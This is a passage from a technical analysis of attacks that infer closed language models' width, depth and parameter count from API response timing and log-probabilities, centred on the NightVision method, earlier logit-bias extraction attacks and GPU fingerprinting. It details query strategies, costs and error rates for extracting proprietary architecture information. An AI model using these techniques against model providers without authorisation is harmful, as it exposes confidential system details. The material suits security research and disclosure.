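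Linear attention removes the term that is quadratic in prompt length by updating a fixed-size summary as it processes the prompt. It has little advantage on short prompts, where attention takes little compute anyway. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), its throughput exceeds that of full attention from about 8,000 tokens onward.

The same paper describes recent frontier models that mix linear attention with either a small number of full-attention layers or sliding-window layers. Full-attention layers leave a weak squared term in prefill time, while sliding-window layers leave none. For a model with sliding-window layers, the fitted law would therefore give a depth near zero, however carefully the attacker measured.

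Grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, is much less of a problem. It lowers d_kv and saves memory, but every query head still makes its own comparisons, so the squared term stays the same. It is also common. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counts 65 models that use it among 101 open designs. Some combine it with sliding windows or other savings, so fewer than 65 fit the law.

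### What a mixture of experts does to the linear term

Experts replace the feed-forward step, so they change the compute needed for the weight matrices but not for attention. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has a feed-forward width of 768 and 8 experts process each token, so the effective width for timing is 8 × 768 = 6,144. With that value and the correct head width, the crossover is about 6,900 tokens, or 4,100 after the correction for efficiency. If every token passed through all 128 experts, the crossover would be about 76,000 tokens before that correction.

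A mixture of experts can make the fitted law easier to use, because attention starts to dominate at shorter prompts. But the number of experts doesn't appear in the squared term, and the linear term would give at most the number of active parameters.

This limits what timing can show about the largest models, because every major open-weight frontier model in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*.

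### The leading open models of 2026

The open models that Ellis and colleagues timed are small, and the best open models no longer use full attention in every layer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks language models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in late October, shortly before its developer, Moonshot, released the weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for first among the models whose weights were already available.

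Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 is a good test of the crossover formula because its dimensions are public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes these figures from the released configuration and describes a full-attention share of about a quarter as the most common in 2026. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the model's width as 7,168.

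The feed-forward part of the formula doesn't apply directly. The SGLang team, which develops a serving system, explains that each layer sends a token to 16 of 896 routed experts plus 2 shared ones, and that the routed experts work in a compressed space half as wide as the model. It is easier to start from the 104 billion active parameters, which require 2.08 × 10¹¹ operations per token at two operations each.

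Calculating the operations for attention requires the head width. A scaled-down test version of the model on Hugging Face, *kimi k3*, lists 96 heads for the original, with a head size of 128 in the linear layers. If the full-attention layers use the same size, the heads in each layer have a combined width of 12,288. The 24 full-attention layers then perform 4 × 12,288 × 24, or about 1.18 million, operations per token for every token in the prompt. Dividing the first figure by this one gives a crossover of about 176,000 tokens, or 106,000 after the correction. If all 93 layers had full attention, the crossover would be about 46,000 tokens.

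An attacker who knew the width and assumed Llama's proportions would expect a corrected crossover of 28,000 tokens. They would send prompts of 14,000 to 56,000 tokens and mostly measure the weight matrices. With much longer prompts, the law would give 24 × 12,288 ÷ 7,168, or about 41 layers, when the model has 93. The error would be larger if the heads were not wider than the model, because the extra head width partly makes up for the missing layers.

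According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, those 24 layers switch to sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro, with an indexer selecting up to 2,048 positions for each query. At the end of a 1-million-token prompt, that is about 0.2% of the text. None of the 93 layers has full attention any more, and the remaining squared term comes mainly from the indexer.

DeepSeek's V4 models go further by combining compressed and sparse attention to handle long contexts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model needs 27% of the operations of its predecessor to process a token at a context of 1 million tokens. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model whose computation per token during decode rises by a quarter between 4,000 tokens of context and 1 million. Based on the operation counts for Llama 3.1 8B, the same increase in context would multiply that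 model's computation per token by about 35, if it could accept a prompt that long.

V4.1 Flash also breaks the link between prefill time and depth because most prompt tokens skip the full computation in the upper 20 of its 40 layers. The keys and values for those layers come directly from the output of layer 20. This nearly halves the computation in prefill, which uses 8 billion parameters per token, compared with 16 billion in decode. Even perfect prefill timing would tell an attacker little about the upper half of the model, and even less about its total of 552 billion parameters or the 196 billion more in a separate lookup memory.

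ByteByteGo reports that Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 in February 2026. A later version, GLM-5.4, runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so each token passes through 106 layers although the model contains only 78, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The linear term in its prefill time therefore depends on the 106 passes, while its parameter count depends on the 78 stored layers. An attacker who correctly counted the passes and multiplied by the weights per layer would overestimate the size of the stack by 36%.

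None of this shows what the closed models use, but the curve that Epoch AI fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol's response times also has a crossover, at about 1.2 million tokens, where its squared term would equal its linear one. A Llama-style model would need a width of roughly 300,000, about 40 times Kimi K3's width, to have its corrected crossover there. More likely, GPT-5.6 Sol limits attention in most of its layers, or OpenAI assigns more chips to longer prompts. Either way, Epoch AI's longest prompts, at about 900,000 tokens, were too short for attention to dominate as the fitted law requires.

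## Telling depth apart from width

Even when a model follows the scaling law exactly, an attacker can infer only the product of its depth and width (L × d) from its response times. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its product is 131,072. A model with 64 layers and a width of 2,048 would have the same product, as would one with 16 layers and a width of 8,192. The table shows what an attacker who had measured Llama's slope perfectly would conclude from different guesses about its width.

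| Assumed width | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 64 | 4.0 billion |
| 2,458 (60% of the true width) | 53 | 4.8 billion |
| **4,096 (true width)** | **32** | **8.0 billion** |
| 5,120 | 26 | 10.0 billion |
| 8,192 | 16 | 16.1 billion |

The timing fixes the product of depth and width, L × d, and the attacker divides it by an assumed width to get the depth. If that width is 40% too low, the depth comes out at 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times its true value, or 67% too high. The parameter count comes out 40% too low, because it is proportional to the assumed width. The weights in the layers grow with L × d², which is the fixed product times d, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back also grow with d. Overestimating the width by 40% causes a smaller error in the depth, which comes out 29% too low.

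### Why output scores reveal the width

The best-tested way to find a model's width, d, uses its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The model computes them by multiplying the last token's final vector by a fixed matrix. That vector has only d numbers, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary (128,256 for Llama 3.1 8B), so the logits can't all vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the fixed matrix makes the third token's score 2x − y, where x and y are the scores of the first two. The prompt changes x and y but not this formula, so a table of scores for a thousand prompts would have three columns, only two of them independent.

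An attacker can put the scores for n prompts in a table Q. Then Q = WH, where W is the fixed matrix and H holds the final vectors for all the prompts. The rank of Q, which is the number of linearly independent rows or columns it has, can't exceed d because H has only d rows. With more than d varied prompts, the rank normally equals d, so the attacker can find the width by computing the rank.

Rounding errors complicate the count by making every row look slightly independent. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore computed the table's singular values, which measure how strongly it varies in each independent direction, and looked for where they suddenly drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values rose with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048 and then stopped.

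The method's width estimate was off by at most one on five of the six open models tested. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but the method gave 757 because the model's final vectors varied in only 757 directions at its default precision.

A provider could also deliberately make the last layer misleading. Carlini and colleagues widened GPT-2 Small's final matrix and added random noise to the vector, which made the model appear to have a width of 1,024. An attacker who used that width to interpret a timing slope would underestimate the number of layers by a quarter.

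### Recovering commercial widths in 2024

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers use logit bias to raise the scores of chosen tokens by up to 100. The researchers combined these features by adding a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. All five log-probabilities include the same normalising term, so subtracting one from another removes it. Subtracting the known bias as well gives the original difference between each of the four tokens' scores and the top token's score. The attacker needs to repeat this only until it has covered somewhat more tokens than the model's width, rather than the whole vocabulary.

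With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also recovered the entire output matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, except for a transformation that can't be determined from the models' outputs.

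In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found much the same attack and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's service gave slightly different scores when they repeated a query, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware, so they had to work out which copy had answered. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that about 500 corrupted outputs had raised the count.

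A reply posted online, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, argues for a width of 4,608. That number is inside the measured range and equals 9 × 512, and the multiple of 9 suits Nvidia's A100 chip, which divides its work among 108 processors. The post puts the odds of 4,608 at about even. It seems the better guess because it explains the measurement without assuming corrupted outputs, but only OpenAI can confirm the width. The choice would affect a timing estimate modestly, since a slope that implied 32 layers at a width of 4,608 would imply 36 at 4,096.

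OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Using logit bias and log-probabilities together made the attack about ten times cheaper, so the researchers proposed, among other remedies, forbidding the combination. Removing log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until it becomes the model's top choice and infer its score from the bias required. The researchers' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the method they used on OpenAI's models.

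Both attacks still needed logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but they warned that removing it would deprive customers of a way to block words and steer the text.

### Building the table one score at a time

NightVision's first stage fills a similar table without logit bias, which major providers have since removed or restricted. Without it, an attacker sees a token's score only when the model outputs that token, so they have to send the same prompt repeatedly until unlikely tokens appear.

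Ordinary prompts don't work for this because the model nearly always picks one of a few sensible continuations. Ellis and colleagues look for high-entropy prompts, which lead the model to spread its probability over many tokens. Their prompts are five random characters drawn from sets such as emoji, Braille, Arabic and mathematical symbols. A search program changes one character at a time and keeps the changes that raise the entropy. They also raise the temperature to 2, which they say is the maximum on most current APIs. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

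The prompt matters more than the temperature. In one example, the 100 most likely tokens after a low-entropy prompt accounted for 95% of the probability at the lower temperature and 34% at the higher one. After a high-entropy prompt, they accounted for 68% and 14%, respectively.

They use 20,000 such prompts and sample one token from each up to a million times. This produces a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each token in the vocabulary, and many gaps where a token never appeared. They repeatedly delete whichever row or column has the largest share of gaps until no gaps remain. The remaining columns are the common set, the tokens that the model produced at least once under every remaining prompt. The remaining table needs at least d rows and d columns, because a smaller one can't have a rank of d.

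The last step is to find the rank. Ellis and colleagues compute eigenvalues, which here are the squares of the singular values, and sort them from largest to smallest. In the 2024 attacks, the values dropped sharply at the true width. In NightVision's sampled table, they decline gradually into the rounding noise, and only a bend marks the width. A detector sets a lower and an upper limit for the bend, picks the point of sharpest curvature between them, and rounds up to the next multiple of 128, since designers usually choose round numbers. For OLMo 3 7B, the limits were 3,585 and 4,730, on either side of the true width of 4,096.

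### How accurate the width estimates are

Across 32 open models, the average error was 23%. The estimate was within 10% for 12 models, including 4 for which it was exactly right.

The average error for the MoE models was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that sending each token through a few experts makes the independent directions appear sooner. A simpler explanation may be the models' width, since every MoE model they tested has a width of 2,048 or less, and narrow models need a smaller common set. Commercial MoE models may be much wider (Kimi K3 has a width of 7,168), so the 9% error is a poor guide to how well the method would work on them.

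The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, came from dense models in the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the detector limits were 1,655 and 3,077, both well below the true width of 4,096. Ellis and colleagues explain that the eigenvalues had not saturated, meaning that even a million samples per prompt had not exposed all the independent directions clearly enough. In that case, the method can give only a lower bound on the width. Even with a perfect timing slope, a width between those limits would give a depth of 43 to 79 layers instead of 32.

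NightVision's sampling theory gives the number of samples needed in the ideal case, where every token is equally likely. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 1.1 million samples per prompt before 4,096 tokens had appeared under all 20,000 prompts, slightly more than the limit of 1 million. OLMo 2 7B is equally wide but has a smaller vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so it would need about 880,000, and NightVision did estimate its width to within 30%. Deleting difficult prompts lowers these requirements, and unequal token probabilities raise them. Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Granite 3 models have only about 49,000 tokens and their family was also among the worst.

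For the larger models alone, at a budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average error was about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. If the width error simply carried through to the other estimates, a width 40% too low should make the parameter count only 40% too low. One possible reason for the larger error is that NightVision corrects for hardware speed using other models whose widths the attacker has also estimated. If all those widths are too low by a similar factor, the error cancels out of the depth estimate. The parameter count then depends on the square of the width, so a width 40% too low makes the count 64% too low (0.6² = 0.36). Ellis and colleagues don't discuss this, and averages over different models can't confirm it.

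The often-quoted average error of about 53% for depth and parameter count applies only when the attacker already knows the width.

### What the width costs

Finding the width with NightVision takes between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. Ellis and colleagues calculate that this is 12 to 190 times as expensive as the logit-bias attack. The comparison favors NightVision because it includes only the 23 cases in which NightVision got within 30% of the true width, whereas the logit-bias attack usually finds the width almost exactly.

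*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for the model, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the full budget of 800 billion tokens would cost about $9 million, or half that with the batch processing discount. Sampling 20,000 prompts a million times each would take two and a half years at the highest listed limit of 15,000 requests per minute, if each of the 20 billion samples needed its own standard request. The 10 million tokens for the timing stage, nearly all of them input, would cost about $100.

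This is only an illustration, because GPT-6 Astra doesn't return the log-probabilities that the attack requires.

### Which commercial models still return log-probabilities

The answer at OpenAI depends on the model and on one setting. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells customers to remove the log-probability and temperature parameters unless reasoning effort is "none". Some of the models don't offer that setting:

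| Model | Can turn reasoning off | Log-probabilities under the guide's rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Yes, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Yes, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Yes, with reasoning off |

NightVision's width stage therefore can't run on OpenAI's most capable model. It might run on GPT-6 Sol but not on its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. Epoch AI's timings of those two models gave conflicting hints about which was bigger, and an outsider can't use log-probabilities to compare their widths.

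Tests by customers suggest that OpenAI's slightly older models fit NightVision's assumptions closely. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned a log-probability for the token they produced. Requests for two or more of the most likely tokens caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1, although according to a later post, GPT-5.4 had started to accept them. Another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, also describes getting a single log-probability with reasoning turned off, but an empty list when the customer also asks for output in a fixed format, which NightVision doesn't need.

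One user in the first thread suspected that the service silently ignored the temperature setting and always sampled from the most likely tokens that together make up 98% of the probability. If so, the rarest tokens would never appear, however often the attacker asked, and the common set would be harder to build than it was on Ellis and colleagues' own machines.

OpenAI has withheld log-probabilities for its reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview, according to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Gemini did not yet support them through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, according to a forum reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. The reply doesn't cover Google's own interface.

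OpenAI's documentation therefore supports both of the conflicting descriptions of the typical API, since the API returns one log-probability for some models and only text for others. It returns only text for OpenAI's strongest models, whose size outsiders most want to know.

### Finding the width without any scores

Timing alone might give a rough width. This is a deduction from the operation count with no experiment behind it, and Ellis and colleagues do not attempt it. The crossover length, at which attention and the weight matrices take equal work, depends on a model's width but not on its depth. An attacker could fit the response times to a curve with squared and linear terms in length, then divide the linear coefficient by the squared one to get the crossover. Hardware speed affects both coefficients equally, so it would mostly cancel out.

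Converting the crossover to a width requires an assumption about the model's proportions. Before correcting for GPU efficiency, the crossover for Llama 3.1 8B is 6.5 times the model's width. The next table applies that ratio to other open models. It assumes perfect timing and uses the head widths and active experts from the operation count.

| Model | Crossover (tokens) | Width at Llama's ratio | True width | Error |
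|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 24,704 | 3,801 | 4,096 | −7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23,552 | 3,623 | 4,096 | −12% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12,320 | 1,895 | 2,560 | −26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32,512 | 5,002 | 3,584 | +40% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,912 | 1,063 | 2,048 | −48% |

These errors average about 27%, close to NightVision's 23%, and the attacker would need no log-probabilities and only a tiny fraction of the tokens. But real measurements would add noise, and five models are too few for a fair comparison. The attacker would also have to rely on the linear term that Ellis and colleagues deliberately left out of their law.

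An independent estimate of the parameter count could also separate depth from width. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which Ellis and colleagues cite, estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, using only text. In a dense model with Llama's proportions, the layers hold about 13 × L × d² weights, so dividing their weight count by 13 times the product L × d from timing would give the width, d. A 30% error in the weight count would cause a 30% error in the width. In an MoE model, the calculation fails unless the attacker knows how many experts each layer has, because most of the parameters belong to experts that are idle for any given token.

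Both shortcuts also require the model to use full attention in every layer, and Epoch AI's timings suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 may not.

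## Telling depth apart from hardware speed

Even an attacker who knows a model's exact width can't calculate its depth from a timing slope without β, the coefficient that converts the scaling law's product Lℓ²d into seconds. β depends on the chips, numerical precision and kernels, which a commercial provider can change without telling its customers.

### Four models with the same delay

Llama 3.1 8B takes about two seconds to prefill 32,768 tokens on a chip that sustains 500 trillion operations per second. The table compares this model with others of the same width on other hardware. The comparison assumes ideal scaling, so four chips are four times as fast as one.

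| Layers | Parameters | Hardware | Prefill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.5 billion | One chip, half as fast | 2 seconds |
| **32 (Llama 3.1 8B)** | **8.0 billion** | **One chip** | **2 seconds** |
| 64 | 15.0 billion | One chip, twice as fast at lower precision | 2 seconds |
| 128 | 29.0 billion | Four chips | 2 seconds |

An attacker who had measured β on the single chip would report 32 layers for all four models. Timing more prompt lengths wouldn't help, because depth and hardware speed both scale the whole curve of time against input length without changing its shape.

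Real chips fall short of ideal scaling because chips that split the matrices in each layer have to exchange partial results before they can continue. If four chips were only three times as fast as one, the 128-layer model would appear to have 43 layers. A provider could instead put a complete copy of the model on each chip, which would let it serve four customers at once but wouldn't shorten the wait for any of them. The attacker therefore needs to know how the chips divide the work as well as how many there are.

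The same closed model may also run on several platforms. Artificial Analysis lists four API providers for Claude 4.1 Opus, including Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and reports different performance for each. If their prefill speeds differ, an attacker who used one β for all of them would calculate different depths for the same model.

### NightVision's correction

Ellis and colleagues propose a correction for a target that runs on different hardware from the reference models. The attacker first fits the usual law to the reference models, whose depths are public, to get β. They then fit the same timings to a simpler law that leaves depth out:

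T ≈ γℓ²d + ζ

Here γ is a pooled slope, a single number for all the models on that platform, and ζ is a constant. The attacker repeats this fit for a set of models on the target's platform, using estimated widths. Dividing one pooled slope by the other gives the speed correction:

k = γ(target platform) ÷ γ(reference platform)

Finally, the attacker fits the target model on its own to get its slope, g, and calculates its depth:

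L = g ÷ (kβ)

If the target's platform takes three times as long to do the same work, k should be 3, and dividing by it should remove the slowdown.

Ellis and colleagues tested the correction between Nvidia's H200 and A100 GPUs, in both directions. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is about 3.2 times the A100's, so an attacker who ignored the difference could be wrong by a factor of three. With the correction, the average relative error was about 50%, similar to the error when the reference and target models both ran on H200s. Errors again tended to be smaller for larger models. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the correction compensates for differences in hardware speed without making the estimates less accurate.

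### Why the correction needs models of the right depth

The pooled slope depends on the depth of the models as well as the speed of the hardware. If every model follows the law, leaving depth out of the fit gives a slope of about β times the models' mean depth. (Strictly, this is a weighted mean, and wide models timed on long prompts usually count for more.)

Let M be the mean depth of the reference models, N the mean depth of the models on the target's platform, and s the true slowdown between the platforms. The three slopes are then roughly:

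- γ(reference platform) = βM
- γ(target platform) = sβN
- g = sβL

Substituting these into the formulas gives k = sN ÷ M, and therefore:

estimated depth = true depth × M ÷ N

This result follows from Ellis and colleagues' equations, although they do not derive it. The slowdown cancels out, but the estimate is correct only if the two sets of models have the same mean depth. The assumption Ellis and colleagues state, that changing platforms multiplies every model's time by a constant, isn't enough by itself.

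The next table shows what the formula would return with a reference mean of 32 layers, if all the models had the same width and followed the law exactly.

| True depths on the target's platform | Mean depth | Estimated depths |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 32 and 40 | 32 | 24, 32 and 40 |
| 60, 90 and 120 | 90 | 21, 32 and 43 |
| 16 only | 16 | 32 |
| 120 only | 120 | 32 |

With three deep models, the formula gets their relative depths right but underestimates each model's depth by 64%. With only one model on the platform, N equals the target's depth, and the formula returns 32 whatever that depth is. Ellis and colleagues call the target "held-out", which may mean that they exclude it from the pooled fit. In that case, an attacker with only one model to time couldn't calculate k.

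The H200 and A100 test could not reveal this problem. Ellis and colleagues write that they "additionally repeated" their timing measurements on the two chips, which implies that the same models ran on both, so the mean depths would match. The test does support the assumption that switching between these chips changes every model's speed by a similar factor. It doesn't show what happens when several chips share a request, since their main setup ran each model on a single GPU.

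The models were also fairly similar in depth. Ellis and colleagues list 39, including seven that they used only to develop the method, with 16 to 48 layers and a mean of about 32. Guessing 32 layers for every model, without using the timings, would give an average error of about 23%, or 16% for those with at least 3 billion parameters, compared with 50% for the timing attack. The same guess would be of little use for a model such as Kimi K3, which has 93 layers.

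### Calibrating with open models on the same service

An attacker can avoid the pooled fit by timing an open-weight model on the provider's hardware. The model's depth and width are public, so dividing its slope by their product gives β for that platform. One model is enough in principle, and a second would show whether the result is consistent.

Amazon and Google each sell access to Claude and to open-weight models such as Llama on the same cloud platform. Writers on discussion forums already use the output speeds of the open models to estimate Claude's size, assuming that all the models run on similar machines. An attacker has no such reference point when a company sells only its own closed models.

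Calibrating on a small open model can be misleading even on the same service, because larger models need more chips. At 16-bit precision, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 gigabytes and fit easily on one H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least eight H200s. If the eight chips shared each request and ran each layer eight times as fast, an attacker who had calibrated on Llama would estimate one eighth of the true depth, or 12 layers for a 96-layer model. This error tends to grow with the size of the target, so it could be largest for the frontier models that outsiders most want to measure.

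A very large open model would be a better reference because it also needs many chips. Kimi K3 is large enough, but it doesn't follow the scaling law because most of its layers use linear attention. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B is dense and has full attention in all 126 layers, so it is more suitable if the provider still offers it. The attacker would still have to assume that the provider runs both models on the same number of chips at the same precision.

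### What published hardware details leave open

Providers disclose some of their hardware. Anthropic said in 2025 that it serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips have different speeds, and a customer doesn't learn which type handled a particular request.

Knowing the exact chip would not determine β either. An H200's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit. If the provider may also use one to eight chips per request, the fastest arrangement could, with perfect scaling, be 16 times as fast as the slowest. An attacker who assumed the slowest arrangement when the provider was using the fastest could estimate 6 layers for a 96-layer model.

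Published details would be more useful if they covered the whole setup, including the serving software. An attacker could then measure β by renting the same hardware, running the same software and timing reference models on it, without having to guess how much of the chips' peak speed the provider achieves.

### Hardware traces in a model's answers

The attacker might be able to work out the hardware setup from the model's answers, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that GPU software chooses kernels partly by chip type, and that these kernels add numbers in different orders. Matrix multiplication circuits also round differently from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next.

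*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005 should add up to exactly 1, but an A100 returns 0.99999994 and an H100 returns 0.99999905. Differences this small can build up over billions of operations until they change a word of the model's output. When Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, it gave "yes" a probability of 38% on an A100 and 56% on an H100 with different serving software.

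A model's output often changes when it runs on a different GPU. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model received identical requests on two Nvidia GPUs of the same generation, and its output tokens differed in about 58% of calls. Its accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point, so a customer who looked only at answer quality would probably not notice the difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how output probabilities vary with the number of GPUs, the GPU version and the number of requests processed together.

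Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used these traces to identify hardware. They asked a model for random words, recorded the scores of the 256 most likely tokens at each step, and trained a classifier on the binary digits of those scores. The classifier picked the correct one of 18 combinations of GPU, precision and kernel 84% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

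A second test, closer to commercial conditions, used a model served through SGLang on rented GPUs and queried through an API in OpenAI's format. The classifier identified which of 16 setups was in use with 99% accuracy, including whether two chips shared each request or each chip worked alone. An attacker who could do this to a commercial model would learn most of what β depends on.

But the classifier had been trained on the same model running on each candidate setup. Zhang and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar language models only to see whether it could recognize which of four number formats was in use. Its accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. They reported no test of whether it could identify the GPU behind an unfamiliar language model. The method also needs many scores per token, while NightVision assumes an API that returns only one. In addition, the classifier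 has to be trained on requests processed in batches of the same size as the target's.

Wimbauer and colleagues removed the need for scores. Their prompts include yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a rare string of characters, where a tiny numerical difference can change the answer. They tried 30 combinations of serving engine, attention software and GPU. When the model always chose its most likely token, they identified all three components perfectly with as few as 113 prompts. With random sampling, their average accuracy for the GPU type fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. They did not try to infer how many chips shared a request.

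This method also requires the attacker to know the model and run it on every candidate system to collect training data. Wimbauer and colleagues call this "infeasible for proprietary systems" such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An attacker who wants to find a closed model's depth has no copy to run, and anyone with a copy could read the depth from its configuration file instead of timing the model.

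These methods could still identify the hardware behind an open-weight model on a service that also sells a closed one. The attacker could then rent the same chips and time as many reference models as they liked. But timing the open model on the service already gives β for that model's setup, so identifying the hardware would mostly serve as a check. Neither measurement would show that the closed model runs on the same chips, or the same number of them.

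## How accurate the published estimates are

All the published error figures for estimating a language model's depth from response times seem to come from NightVision. They range from about 15% to more than 100%, depending on the model and on what the attacker already knows about it.

### The timing experiment

Ellis and colleagues timed open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, each alone on one GPU. They sent each model 100 one-token requests at each of 24 prompt lengths, then averaged the times for each length and corrected them for the baseline. They discarded 12 lengths as too short or as outliers and fitted the scaling law to the other 12, giving more weight to lengths with steadier times. The reported errors are for the 32 models they hadn't used to develop the method.

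The stated budget for timing one model is 10 million tokens, but the full procedure can use more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prompts range from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and average 20,000, so 2,400 requests use about 48 million tokens. Ten million tokens would allow only about 20 requests at each length.

The shortfall probably matters little, because the errors for larger models hardly changed with the number of requests. Random noise therefore doesn't cause most of the error, since averaging more requests would have reduced those errors. The more likely cause is that the scaling law describes some models badly, which an attacker can't fix by sending more requests.

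### Errors under different conditions

Average relative errors depend on the conditions:

| Models | Width | Depth error | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 billion parameters | Known | About 53% | About 53% |
| Larger models, about 800 billion tokens each | Estimated | About 25% | About 65% |
| Under 3 billion parameters | Either | Often over 100% | Often over 100% |

An error above 100% can only be an overestimate, so the depth estimates for many of the small models must have been more than twice the true values.

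The 25% figure is puzzling because an attacker who has to estimate the width, with an average error of 40%, apparently finds the depth with about half the error of one who knows the width. The averages may cover different models. Ellis and colleagues describe the group behind the 25% in three different ways: as dense models with at least 2 billion parameters, as models from 4 billion (dense) to 30 billion (MoE), and as dense and MoE models with at least 3 billion. The 53% figure is safer to quote because its conditions are clearer.

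Even the 53% hides large differences between models. Ellis and colleagues single out three results as much better than average:

| Model | True depth | Depth error | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 layers | 16% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 layers | 20% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 layers | 35% | 30% |

The error for Qwen 2.5 7B amounts to four or five layers, and the one for Qwen3 8B to about 13.

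Two IBM models, Granite 3.0 8B and the MoE model Granite 3.0 3B-A800M, are at the other extreme, with context windows of only 4,096 tokens. Under the researchers' rule, the shortest prompt for Granite 3.0 8B should have been about 7,300 tokens. The model can't accept a prompt that long, so they must have used other lengths, which they don't report. The short window is still a convincing explanation for the large errors, because versions 3.1 to 3.3 of the 8B model have the same depth and width, and none is on the list of exceptions.

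If the depth estimates for the two Granite models were each 160% too high, roughly what the scaling law predicts for the 8B model on such short prompts, they would account for about 17 percentage points of the 53% average error across 19 models. Without them, the average would fall to about 40%.

The paper is inconsistent on other points too. The appendix lists an Nvidia H100 for each model and mentions repeat timings on the H200 and A100, but the caption to the main error chart lists the H200. One caption describes the 53% result as assuming perfect knowledge of the width, while the accompanying text describes using the estimated width. Ellis and colleagues also write that they haven't tested the timing estimates on MoE deployments, although their results include MoE models. They may mean commercial deployments.

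### From depth to parameter count

Timing gives only a depth. To get a parameter count (P), Ellis and colleagues put the depth and width into a formula for a Llama-style model:

P = 2Vd + L × (2 + 2r + 3f) × d² + (2L + 1) × d

V is the vocabulary size, r is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads, and f is the feed-forward width divided by the model's width. The three terms count the token tables, the weights in the layers and a few small scaling factors.

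Llama 3.1 8B has r = 1/4 and f = 3.5, so the bracket equals 13 and the formula gives the published 8.03 billion parameters, as in the worked example near the start. This is an easy test because the formula's default ratios come from a model with the same proportions.

The defaults fit other models less well. The next table applies them to models whose exact depth and width the attacker is assumed to know, so all the error comes from the formula.

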